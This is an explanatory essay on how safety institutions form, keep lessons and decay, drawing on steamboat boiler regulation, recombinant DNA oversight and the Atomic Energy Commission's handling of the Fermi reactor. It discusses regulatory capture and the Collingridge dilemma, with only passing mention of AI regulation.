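# How safety institutions begin, remember and decay: historical cases of dual mandates and of technology outrunning correction

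## What is a safety institution, and what does it mean for one to remember or decay?

A safety institution is a body whose task includes finding, judging and correcting the dangers of a technology. Some are government agencies, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees airline safety. Others are part of the company that builds the technology, or are run by an industry to check its own members. Governments and firms have set up such bodies for steam boilers, nuclear reactors, oil rigs, spacecraft, airliners and, most recently, advanced AI systems.

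### Five kinds of body

Safety institutions differ mostly in their powers, and the powers settle what a body can do about a danger once it has found one.

| Kind of body | What it can do | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | Refuse permission before anyone builds or runs the thing, and withdraw permission later | Knows mainly what the applicant submits |
| Inspectorate | Enter a working site, order repairs, fine the owner or close the place | Sees a sample, on certain days |
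| Independent investigator | Take an accident apart and publish the cause | Arrives after the harm, and can recommend but not order |
| In-house safety office | See designs and test results early, and stop work if management has given it that right | Answers to the executives who own the schedule |
| Industry self-regulator | Send experts from one member firm into another, and shame or expel a bad member | Lives on its members' money and consent |

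Real agencies often combine these roles. A nuclear regulator, for example, usually both licenses and inspects reactors. Some regulators also delegate part of the checking to employees of the firm under review.

An investigator with no power to give orders is useful because it has no earlier decision to defend. A regulator that investigates the crash of an aircraft it approved is partly investigating its own decision.

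### The four steps of correction

Correction requires someone to detect a danger, someone to decide what to do about it, someone to enforce the decision, and then the institution to retain the lesson.

A hypothetical ski lift has a brake that slips on very cold mornings. If all goes well, a mechanic notices the slip and reports it. The inspectorate works out that the brake pads harden below minus 20 degrees and decides that mountain lifts need a softer pad. It orders the owner to fit one, checks that he has, and writes the requirement and the reason for it into the maintenance rules.

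Now suppose that the inspectors come only in September, when the pads are soft. They pass the lift every year, however good the rules are and however stiff the fines. Or suppose the mechanic's report does arrive, but two engineers disagree over whether the pad or the grease is at fault. Nobody has the job of settling it, so the lift keeps running. Or suppose the order goes out, but the owner appeals, keeps the lift open over Christmas and pays a fine smaller than one day's takings. In that case the skiers are no safer, even though the inspectorate knows exactly what is wrong.

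A failure to retain the lesson takes longer to show. The owner fits the soft pads and there are no accidents for twelve winters. Then a new manager finds that soft pads wear out twice as fast, and nobody can tell him why the lift uses them. Because the soft pads have prevented accidents, he sees no reason to keep them and goes back to the hard ones.

Each step depends on the one before, so the whole sequence fails if any step fails, and modest weaknesses compound. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the sequence works about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

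The correction lag is the time from when a danger first appears until there is a working remedy. For the lift, it might run from January to October. Whether nine months is long depends on how many new lifts open with the same brake in the meantime.

### Memory and decay

Institutional memory means the lessons an institution keeps in its rules, records, staff and routines so that they outlast the people who learned them. These lessons can be lost in several ways. Staff retire, records go unread, and a routine may last only as long as the equipment it was made for. A rule can remain after people forget why it exists, and then nobody defends it when somebody wants to save money.

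Decay is the loss of an institution's ability to correct problems, whether or not its name, budget or rules survive. Forgetting is one cause. An agency can also lose its best inspectors to better-paid jobs, or its staff can get used to breaches that have not yet led to disaster, which sociologists call the normalization of deviance. The technology can also advance beyond what inspectors are able to check. Scholars have argued most over two other causes, conflicting duties and the influence of industry.

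### Dual mandates

A body has a dual mandate when it must both advance an activity and keep it safe. Advancing the activity may mean promoting it, selling it or earning money from it. The worry is that the body may neglect safety, because promotion has customers and deadlines and nobody can count the accidents that safety work prevents. The standard remedy is separation, a reform that assigns promotion and safety to different bodies.

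Marver Bernstein, a Princeton political scientist, doubted that there was much evidence for the distinction behind this remedy. In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), he argued that where an agency exists to protect health and safety, its aims and the firm's tend to converge. His example was the Atomic Energy Commission, since no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor. He added that when a technology is new and changing fast, the line between regulating it and promoting it may blur or vanish. He also quoted a former member of the Federal Maritime Commission, who pointed out that a regulator that keeps competitors away from a shipping line may promote that line as much as a subsidy would. So an agency can have a dual mandate in practice even if its statute doesn't give it one.

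The argument about reactors is weaker than it looks. No firm wants an unsafe reactor, but a firm may well want a cheaper one and honestly believe it is safe enough. A safety regulator has to decide how much protection to pay for. The firm and its neighbours have different stakes in that decision, because the neighbours bear much of the loss if the firm is wrong.

### Do regulators grow old?

Bernstein is best known for an earlier idea, the four-stage life cycle of regulatory commissions described in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In gestation, organised groups press for a law and get one, usually with a vague mandate. In youth, the commission has the public's attention and acts like a crusader, opening cases on its own initiative and trying new methods. In maturity, the public loses interest, procedure becomes routine, and the commission struggles to defend its budget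 in the legislature without the industry's help. In old age, it guards the status quo, short of staff and behind on its work, until a new law widens its task and the cycle starts over.

Nobody in this story needs to be corrupt. Attention fades, and the industry is the only party still in the room.

The suspicion is older than Bernstein. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. The older such a commission grew, he wrote, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of what became of the Commission. But *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) observes that the letter is a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome, and is not direct evidence of what the Commission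 later did.

Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, tested the life-cycle theory. He reasoned that protecting scattered consumers costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so the budget should reveal Congress's real intentions. He examined appropriations in five fields, including consumer products, workplace safety and nuclear power. In four of them, the figures best fitted his own model, in which agencies drift towards producers when voters lose interest in an issue and can revive when that interest returns. None of the theories fitted the figures for the fifth, the Food and Drug Administration.

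Weingast called these results preliminary, and a budget shows only indirectly whom an agency serves. He was also slightly unfair to the life cycle theory in treating the cycle as one-way, since Bernstein allowed that a new law could restart it. Still, if Weingast's reading of the figures is right, age itself does not cause decline, and decline is not permanent.

### Capture, and how to prove it

Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator towards the interests of those it regulates. The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gave the idea its most famous form, although the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler claimed that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". On this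 view, an agency serves the industry from the start rather than decaying into doing so.

His explanation depends on who has enough at stake to follow an issue. Citizens vote rarely, and on every issue at once. A rule that costs each of them a few dollars is not worth the trouble of learning about, let alone fighting. The same rule may be worth millions to a handful of firms, which will give a political party votes and money in return for it.

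Stigler's main illustration was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, he found higher limits where farms owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, because trucks threatened long-haul railroads less. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent support for the view that interests matter, but hardly proof that industry controls regulation, since the state of the roads also reflects an ordinary public concern about heavy trucks breaking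 them up. A ProMarket retrospective fifty years later called overclaiming perhaps the article's most notable weakness.

Stigler's work is also hard to apply to safety, because the agencies he described mostly decided who could enter a trade and what they could charge. An American Heritage article on federal regulation put such agencies in one group and those that police industrial conduct, including aviation safety, in another. A captured agency that sets fares keeps rivals out, while a captured safety regulator would more likely stop enforcing its rules. Carpenter and Moss call this second pattern corrosive capture, and they think most of the complaints of recent decades concern it.

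But Carpenter and Moss object mainly to the standard of proof. They define capture as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore say what the public interest was, in terms that somebody could refute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, hard enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Evidence of a motive, or that a firm gained, is not enough.

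The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the federal cotton dust standard once they had complied with it. He thought this was presumably because the cost of compliance kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia, a legislature in which change is difficult, or public support would have left the standard just as stable.

They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced. At the end of the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common. If a safety agency is only weakly captured, reform should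 aim to repair it.

Hardly any case meets such a rigorous definition. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss themselves cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American airline routes, as the closest to a proven case, but concede that even there evidence of deliberate industry action is hard to find. The public interest is also hard to define, and Engstrom (2013) points out that people can present virtually any policy as serving it.

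A regulator may also come to think like the industry simply through years of daily contact. This does not meet the definition of capture unless firms set out to bring it about, but the lift's brake would still slip. Because an institution can lose its ability to correct without anyone capturing it, decay has to be the broader idea and needs its own test.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a perfectly independent institution faces a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology, but these two conditions tend to hold at different times. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, summarizes the argument that a young technology is easy to change, but its effects become evident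 only once people have deployed it, scaled it up and arranged other things around it. By then change is expensive, and many people have reasons to resist it.

In terms of the four steps, detection tends to come late, and each year of delay makes enforcement harder. Collingridge recommended corrigibility, which means preferring choices that will still be easy to reverse if they turn out badly.

A technology can also go through a capability jump, which is a rise in power, scale or reach large enough that earlier safety evidence no longer covers it. Both sides of the dilemma then apply at once, because people know as little about the dangers as they did in the early days, while the customers, the investment and the dependence all remain.

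### Telling decay from a change of policy

Critics of an agency often describe a policy change they dislike as decline. Engstrom's point suggests a way to avoid that dispute, which is to judge the institution against its own stated duty rather than the public interest. By that test, an institution decays when it loses the ability to carry out a duty it still has, whereas a legitimate change of policy alters the duty itself. If a legislature decides in open debate to accept more risk in return for cheaper electricity, a regulator that then enforces the looser rule is working as it should, even if the decision was unwise. Carpenter and Moss draw a similar line when they say that deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than a regulator's own retreat from its statute.

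Decay can be detected by comparing each step of an institution's work with how the institution once performed it. Possible signs are that reports of danger take longer to reach someone who can act on them, findings pile up without decisions, or orders end in repeated extensions. The strongest sign is the return of a danger for which the institution once had a remedy. If any of these gets worse and no law or published decision accounts for the change, decay is the likely explanation. Decay is easier to establish than capture because it does not require proof of intent, but for the same reason a finding of decay does not establish who is to blame.

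Some cases remain hard to classify. A legislature may legitimately vote to halve the number of inspectors without reducing their duties, but the result is still decay because the institution can no longer do what the law requires of it. An agency that relaxes a safety limit has learned something if new tests came first and it published them, but the change is a sign of decay if the agency moved the limit to fit breaches that had already happened.

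Accidents are a poor guide to whether a safety institution has decayed. A sound institution can have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and a decayed one can avoid accidents for years by luck. The ski lift would run well through several mild winters even with the wrong pads back on its brake.

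## What brings a safety institution into being?

Most safety institutions begin after people have died, but a few begin before anyone has been hurt. The US Congress set up federal steamboat inspection after boiler explosions had killed thousands of people. American biologists, by contrast, asked for oversight of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, before it had harmed anyone.

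### Why steamboat boilers burst

Boats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries used high-pressure steam engines, which suited a region where fuel was plentiful and both money and skill were scarce. The typical boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Two flues, pipes that carry hot gas from the fire, ran through the water inside. A boat might have up to seven boilers.

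Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain that the pump feeding water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires going anyway, because raising steam again at every stop would have taken time. As the water boiled away, the fire heated bare metal, which weakened and could give way. People on the river knew that explosions were linked to low water in the boilers, but they didn't know why. Some of the engineers had trained for only three months.

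The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. A document printed for the U.S. Congress placed 207 of 272 confirmed steamboat accidents on the western rivers.

### The experiments

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury funded the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to study boiler explosions. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836 a team led by Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran experiments on boilers and blew some up in a quarry outside the city.

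The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. When they pumped fresh water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and the more water they injected, the further it fell. Others had thought the water would flash into vapour and burst the shell, which gave engineers who believed it a reason not to refill a boiler that was running dry. The team also found that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

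For more than ten years, few of the people who ran boilers saw this evidence, though it was the best available on the causes of explosions. The Institute printed 500 copies of the report and also published it in its own journal. The Commissioner of Patents did not issue long extracts until 1849, in a report of his own with a print run of 10,000.

### The Act of 1838

Congress found it easier to pay for research than to pass a law. A bill for federally funded inspections failed in 1832. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard law paper, lists the obstacles: owners objected, nobody agreed on the causes, and, most seriously, many doubted that its power to regulate commerce let Congress interfere with private property.

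The Senate passed a steamboat safety bill early in 1838, but the House acted only after the *Moselle* blew up. All four of its boilers exploded on 25 April, moments after it left a landing in Cincinnati, and about 150 people died. In July Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation.

The Act left the inspector dependent on the boat's owner. A federal judge appointed an inspector when an owner or captain applied for one, and the owner paid the inspector five dollars per inspection. Langlois and colleagues point out that the inspector had no other income from the job. A strict inspector could therefore lose customers to a lenient one.

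He also had no standard to judge the boiler by. The Act required him to certify whether, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but it set no pressure limit, no thickness for the iron and no test. A thorough inspector could look for cracks, but looking at a boiler shows little about how much pressure it can hold.

One rule did deal with boats at the dock. The crew had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. This eased the steam pressure but did not replace the water that boiled away while the pump stood idle.

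Congress relied on the courts for the rest. A crew member whose negligence killed someone was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years of hard labour. In a suit for damages, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. But few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay a judgment.

### The Act of 1852

On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing another steamboat on the Hudson, was wrecked just outside New York, killing at least seventy people. Congress passed a second steamboat Act 33 days later. The wreck more likely sped up a bill already in progress than prompted a new one, because the Act has 44 sections and sets inspectors' salaries port by port, and hardly anyone could have drafted that in a month. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note that looks to the steamboat acts for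 lessons on AI regulation, nevertheless treats the wreck as the cause.

Parts of the industry wanted the new law. Eastern owners tended to oppose it, but western owners disliked the old inspection system. Owners also pushed for the government to license engineers, which may have spared them some of the cost of training and choosing engineers themselves. This partly fits Stigler's theory that industries seek out their own regulation, though western owners also had an honest reason to want fewer explosions.

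The U.S. Congress changed almost everything that had been weak in the 1838 law. The new inspectors received fixed salaries, from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans, and an inspector who took any other payment lost his post. Langlois and colleagues write that the government now paid for inspections instead of the owners, but under the statute each owner still owed a yearly fee of $20 to $35. That fee went to the Treasury, so inspectors no longer depended on the goodwill of the owners whose boats they judged.

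Inspectors also had to hold new high-pressure boilers of the usual size to a working pressure of no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Once a year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working limit. Because water barely compresses, a weak boiler would leak or split during the test instead of exploding. Makers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Every boiler also needed a water supply that worked "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which at last dealt with the danger at the dock.

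Congress made these rules enforceable. A passenger steamer could not get a licence to sail without proof of compliance. Inspectors could order repairs between annual visits, summon witnesses and revoke the licence of a careless engineer or pilot. Engineers had to report defects on their own boats. Nine supervising inspectors met each year to agree on common rules. The Act also provided for learning from explosions, by having the supervising inspectors collect evidence on what caused them for a report to Congress.

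### How many lives did it save?

In the best-known study of the episode, "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), John G. Burke argued that repeated disasters and pressure from people who understood the technology wore down the belief that an owner's self-interest was enough to protect the public. In his account, an unregulated system failed and the federal government stepped in, badly at first and then well.

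Langlois and colleagues disputed the first half of that story. Traffic on the western rivers grew enormously, which makes raw death counts misleading, so they calculated explosions and deaths per million person-miles, counting crew as well as passengers. They concluded that boats had been getting steadily safer long before 1852. Multiplying their rates by their traffic estimates gives the following totals.

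| Years | Boiler explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 0.25 |
| 1839–1844 | 48 | 366 | 0.08 |
| 1845–1852 | 103 | 1,191 | 0.10 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 0.03 |

The death rate fell unevenly. It dropped by about two-thirds after the 1830s, rose slightly in the years before the second Act, and then fell by more than 70%. This pattern supports Burke more than Langlois and colleagues allow. But simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because the large drop after 1838 followed a law that hardly anyone thinks worked. Langlois and colleagues never found an effect of the 1838 Act when they allowed for the general trend.

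The 1852 Act did appear to reduce explosions. In the study's main model, explosions per person-mile after the Act were about 65% lower than they would otherwise have been. Actual explosions were also below the level projected from the earlier trend in every year from 1853 to 1860, but the gap narrowed. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but only 1.7 times in 1860.

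These estimates come from a first draft with 36 yearly observations, only eight of them after the law. Better equipment was also spreading just before 1852, including glass water gauges and the "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boiler while the boat stood still. The Act required gauges and a constant water supply, so nobody can cleanly separate the law's effect from the equipment's. The Act probably saved many lives on the western rivers, but the 65% is only a rough estimate.

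The Act looks better still in comparisons that start from 1852. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before it passed. The figures from Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so either explosions on eastern boats killed hundreds more or the larger count includes other kinds of wreck. In 1853 a supporter of the law claimed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in seven months. That is a little optimistic but not absurd, since the western rivers had only ten deaths from explosions that year. The same magazine complained in *Steamboat Inspectors* that the new officials had been "too free and easy" with owners.

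Fear of explosions also depended on more than the average risk. In the late 1840s, steamboat boiler explosions killed roughly 0.1 people per million person-miles, about the same death rate as American cars in the 1940s, although the car figures count vehicle-miles. Hunter thought that the shock of individual disasters, often close to home, moved legislators more than any total did. This helps explain why Congress acted when it did and why its laws covered what had just gone wrong.

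### What the steamboat law did not cover

The Act of 1852 applied to passenger steamers but exempted ferries and tugs, and it left much of the daily work to local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana* left Vicksburg with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. The boilermaker had at first insisted on more extensive repairs, but gave in under pressure from the boat's crew. The boiler exploded near Memphis, probably killing more than 1,700 people. The rules would have kept the boat at the dock if anyone had enforced them.

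In 1866 Congress passed another *Act to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers*, which also dealt with inspectors' salaries. In 1871 it extended the safety rules to steamers that carried only freight and put the inspectors under a central authority.

None of this helped people who worked beside boilers on land. Private bodies helped to protect them. According to Design World, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened a year after the *Sultana* disaster, and its inspectors set high standards for building boilers. An insurer has a direct reason to inspect well because it pays for explosions, but it can inspect only its customers' boilers. Hartford still recorded 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897.

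The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), founded in 1880, issued a code for testing boilers in 1884. It didn't issue a code for building them until 1915, after Massachusetts had written its own rules. Engineers could write a standard, but they needed a state legislature or an insurer to enforce it.

### An institution without an accident

The biologists working on recombinant DNA raised the alarm about it themselves. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off.

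In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published an open letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. NIH did so that October, and the committee became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Researchers appear to have kept to the moratorium, although it was voluntary.

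In February 1975, about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had almost no data on the risks of recombinant DNA research, but agreed to let most of it resume under precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. The riskiest work would require laboratories with sealed cabinets and filtered air. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. They agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do at all. The organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, which made agreement easier but gave critics fair grounds for complaint.

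NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory containment and banned several types of experiment. Following them was a condition of NIH funding, so a university that broke them could lose its grants. A company that took no federal money could ignore them, although many firms said they would comply. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but it passed none of them.

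NIH had a kind of dual mandate because it both funded the research and decided how dangerous it was, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and licensed reactors. An agency in that position may be reluctant to find that research it funds is hazardous. But funding was the only leverage any federal body had over the laboratories, so they could easily have ignored a separate committee with no grants to withhold. After complaints that scientists were judging themselves, the government enlarged the committee in the late 1970s and gave more seats to people from outside biology.

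### Relaxing the rules, and the end of the committee

Evidence then began to replace guesswork. Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Researchers also put the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. NIH began to loosen the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only light precautions or none.

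This looks more like learning than decay, because the tests came before the rules were loosened. But much of the evidence concerned only one species of bacterium, and many of the people who interpreted it were eager to get on with their research. Their judgment now looks sound, since decades of widespread use have passed without a known epidemic.

The committee took on a second task, reviewing proposed human gene therapy trials in public. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve these trials, leaving approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while the committee continued to discuss novel cases. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a gene therapy trial in Pennsylvania. It then emerged that researchers running similar trials had not promptly reported most serious side effects to NIH, although its rules required them to. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews of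 individual trials and replaced the committee with a body to advise on new biotechnologies in general.

There is a good case that the committee's job was finished. The danger that worried Berg had not appeared, local biosafety committees still checked experiments, and the FDA had legal powers over gene therapy that the committee never had. A second federal review of a routine trial took time and added little. NIH publicly announced the change and gave its reasons.

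The change can be seen as decay because the FDA did not take over the committee's debates about the risks of unfamiliar treatments, which patients and journalists could listen to. The FDA reviews applications largely in confidence. The change also came only months after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, a sign that genetics was still raising new problems. The poor reporting of side effects before Gelsinger's death suggests that the committee's oversight had been weakening long before it closed.

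On balance, the interpretation that the job was finished is stronger for laboratory safety and routine trials. Public discussion of new kinds of experiment is harder to call finished, because each new technique makes it necessary again.

### Legal powers and expert trust

Steamboat deaths persuaded enough members of Congress to override property owners and give inspectors the power to keep a boat from sailing. The law took 36 years, from 1816 to 1852, and was written narrowly for steamboats carrying passengers. Only Congress could change it, and Congress usually paid attention only after another disaster.

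Asilomar produced rules much faster, and NIH could revise them as the evidence changed without waiting for a vote. Researchers accepted them largely because people they respected had written them. This approach worked in a small field where most American laboratories depended on the same funder, but it would have been much harder among hundreds of competing steamboat owners.

This kind of trust was also never tested hard, because the evidence soon justified letting scientists do most of what they wanted, and the committee rarely had to keep refusing people for years. If the mice had fallen ill, NIH would have needed to hold back a promising field, including companies it could not command, and nobody knows whether respect for the experts would have been enough.

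## What happened when one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power?

From 1954 to 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was legally required both to help a nuclear power industry grow and to protect the public from its hazards.

The fullest accounts come from J. Samuel Walker and his co-authors, historians employed by the AEC's successor. They had access to the internal records and say the agency did not restrict their conclusions. The successor may have been willing to accept criticism of the AEC, but the historians quote much of the damaging material from minutes and letters.

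### Three jobs for one agency

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, and private companies could not own reactors. The AEC's main job was to make weapons. Five commissioners appointed by the president decided policy by majority vote, and a general manager ran the staff.

Congress opened nuclear power to private firms in 1954. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), the country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. The new Act required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage the commercial use of nuclear power, and protect people from its hazards.

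Utilities were interested but wary, because early plants would cost more to build and run than coal plants and might have accidents. So in 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its laboratories, pay for some of the research they did themselves, and waive its charges for the use of nuclear fuel for seven years.

A small regulatory staff under Harold Price wrote the safety rules and licensed each reactor in two steps, first with a permit to build and later with a licence to operate. The staff had no research programme of its own, so it relied on information from applicants, the AEC's reactor developers and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried, as did many of his colleagues, that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

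At first the regulators and the reactor developers both answered to the AEC's general manager. In 1961 the AEC made Price director of regulation, reporting directly to the commissioners. After that, only the commissioners were in charge of both promotion and safety. Price could still only give advice on the AEC's own reactors (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

### An overseer that wanted more reactors

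Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and almost all atomic legislation went through it. By the early 1960s the committee also authorised the AEC's whole budget, and the AEC had no rival committee to turn to if it displeased this one.

The Joint Committee used this power mostly to demand more reactors, sooner. Its best-known member, Chet Holifield, a California Democrat nicknamed "Mr. Atomic Energy", co-sponsored a 1956 bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself. The House narrowly defeated it, but the AEC now knew that Congress might take the programme away from private companies if they moved too slowly. In the 1960s the committee often complained that licensing held the industry back. Walker calls its relationship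 with the AEC symbiotic, and finds that public opposition to nuclear power drew the two closer.

The committee could still criticize the AEC fiercely when it had another reason to quarrel with it. In 1956 the committee's Democrats wanted the government to build reactors, while the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted private companies to do it. Strauss and the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, also detested each other. Without these quarrels, the public might have heard much less about the Fermi reactor.

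### The Fermi reactor: doubts and a permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder can produce at least as much fuel as it uses by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool the reactor. The group named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

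A small AEC breeder reactor in Idaho had just had a bad accident. In November 1955, scientists were testing it with the coolant flow cut back when an operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two ways to shut it down. Part of the fuel melted. The incident took about two seconds. Investigators later concluded that the fuel rods had bowed in the heat, which sped up the reaction.

On 6 June 1956, the outside experts on the safeguards committee reported that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure that the Fermi reactor could run at its site without danger to the public. They wanted many more experiments and doubted that the results would arrive before the plant was due to open.

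Harvey Brooks, a Harvard engineer on the committee, was one of its optimists, but he worried that nobody had built a prototype. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) quotes his warning that new technologies always bring "serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers", often in some apparently trivial detail. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view and leave the decision about how much risk the national programme was worth to the commissioners, who were also responsible for making the programme succeed.

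Strauss then accidentally embarrassed the agency on 28 June by telling a House subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although the agency had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the experts' conclusions to the same subcommittee, mainly to argue for more research money. He was also worried about safety, and he told Anderson about the report that day.

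When Anderson asked for the report, the AEC offered it on the understanding that the Joint Committee would keep it confidential, and he sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked, and the AEC refused outright. AEC officials argued, reasonably, that advisers write less frankly when outsiders will read their letters. But Price had already given a copy to one outsider, the company, in June. When the commissioners learned of this in the autumn, they released the report and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

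The AEC had already issued the permit on 4 August by three votes to one, with Murray voting against. The company had promised to carry out many of the tests that the experts wanted, and the AEC made clear that the reactor could not run until the safety questions were settled. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily allow construction on so little assurance, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

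Price told the commissioners that everyone agreed on what the known safety problems were. They disagreed only about how likely someone was to solve them in time. Bernstein had argued that no firm wants an unsafe reactor, and nobody in this case wanted one. But the evidence could support either optimism or pessimism, and the AEC had a strong reason to be optimistic.

The experts' chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues a week later that the Commission had not gone against their advice, because it had tied the permit to further research. He called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution".

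### The Fermi reactor in court and in operation

At the end of August, three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Anderson had urged the head of the car workers' union to act, and the Joint Committee's staff director had offered informal technical help. The unions were worried about safety, but they also supported publicly owned power and had a motive to embarrass a Republican administration.

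The AEC granted the hearing but let construction continue. It assigned some employees to take part in the hearing and kept them apart from those advising the commissioners, an early attempt to separate roles within the agency. Strauss insisted that this set no precedent. Price then wrote to forbid AEC employees to testify voluntarily for anyone but the agency, and to warn consultants that doing so might break conflict-of-interest law. The general manager later explained that the warning was narrower than it sounded, but no atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions.

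The AEC upheld its own permit in May 1959, nearly three years after issuing it. The unions went to court, where the main question was whether the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. They argued that it did, because a finished plant would create "irresistible pressure" to let it run. The AEC replied that the company knew it was risking its money and had no promise of an operating licence.

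In June 1960 a federal appeals court sided with the unions, two to one. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, seven to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that reactors were changing so quickly that engineers might solve existing problems during construction. He also took Congress's failure to change the procedure as approval of it. Anderson had already told the government's lawyers that the Joint Committee had kept quiet only because the case was in court.

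Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting with Hugo Black, noted that the Act treated a construction permit as a kind of licence. He called the majority's approach "light-hearted", because after a company has spent millions "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

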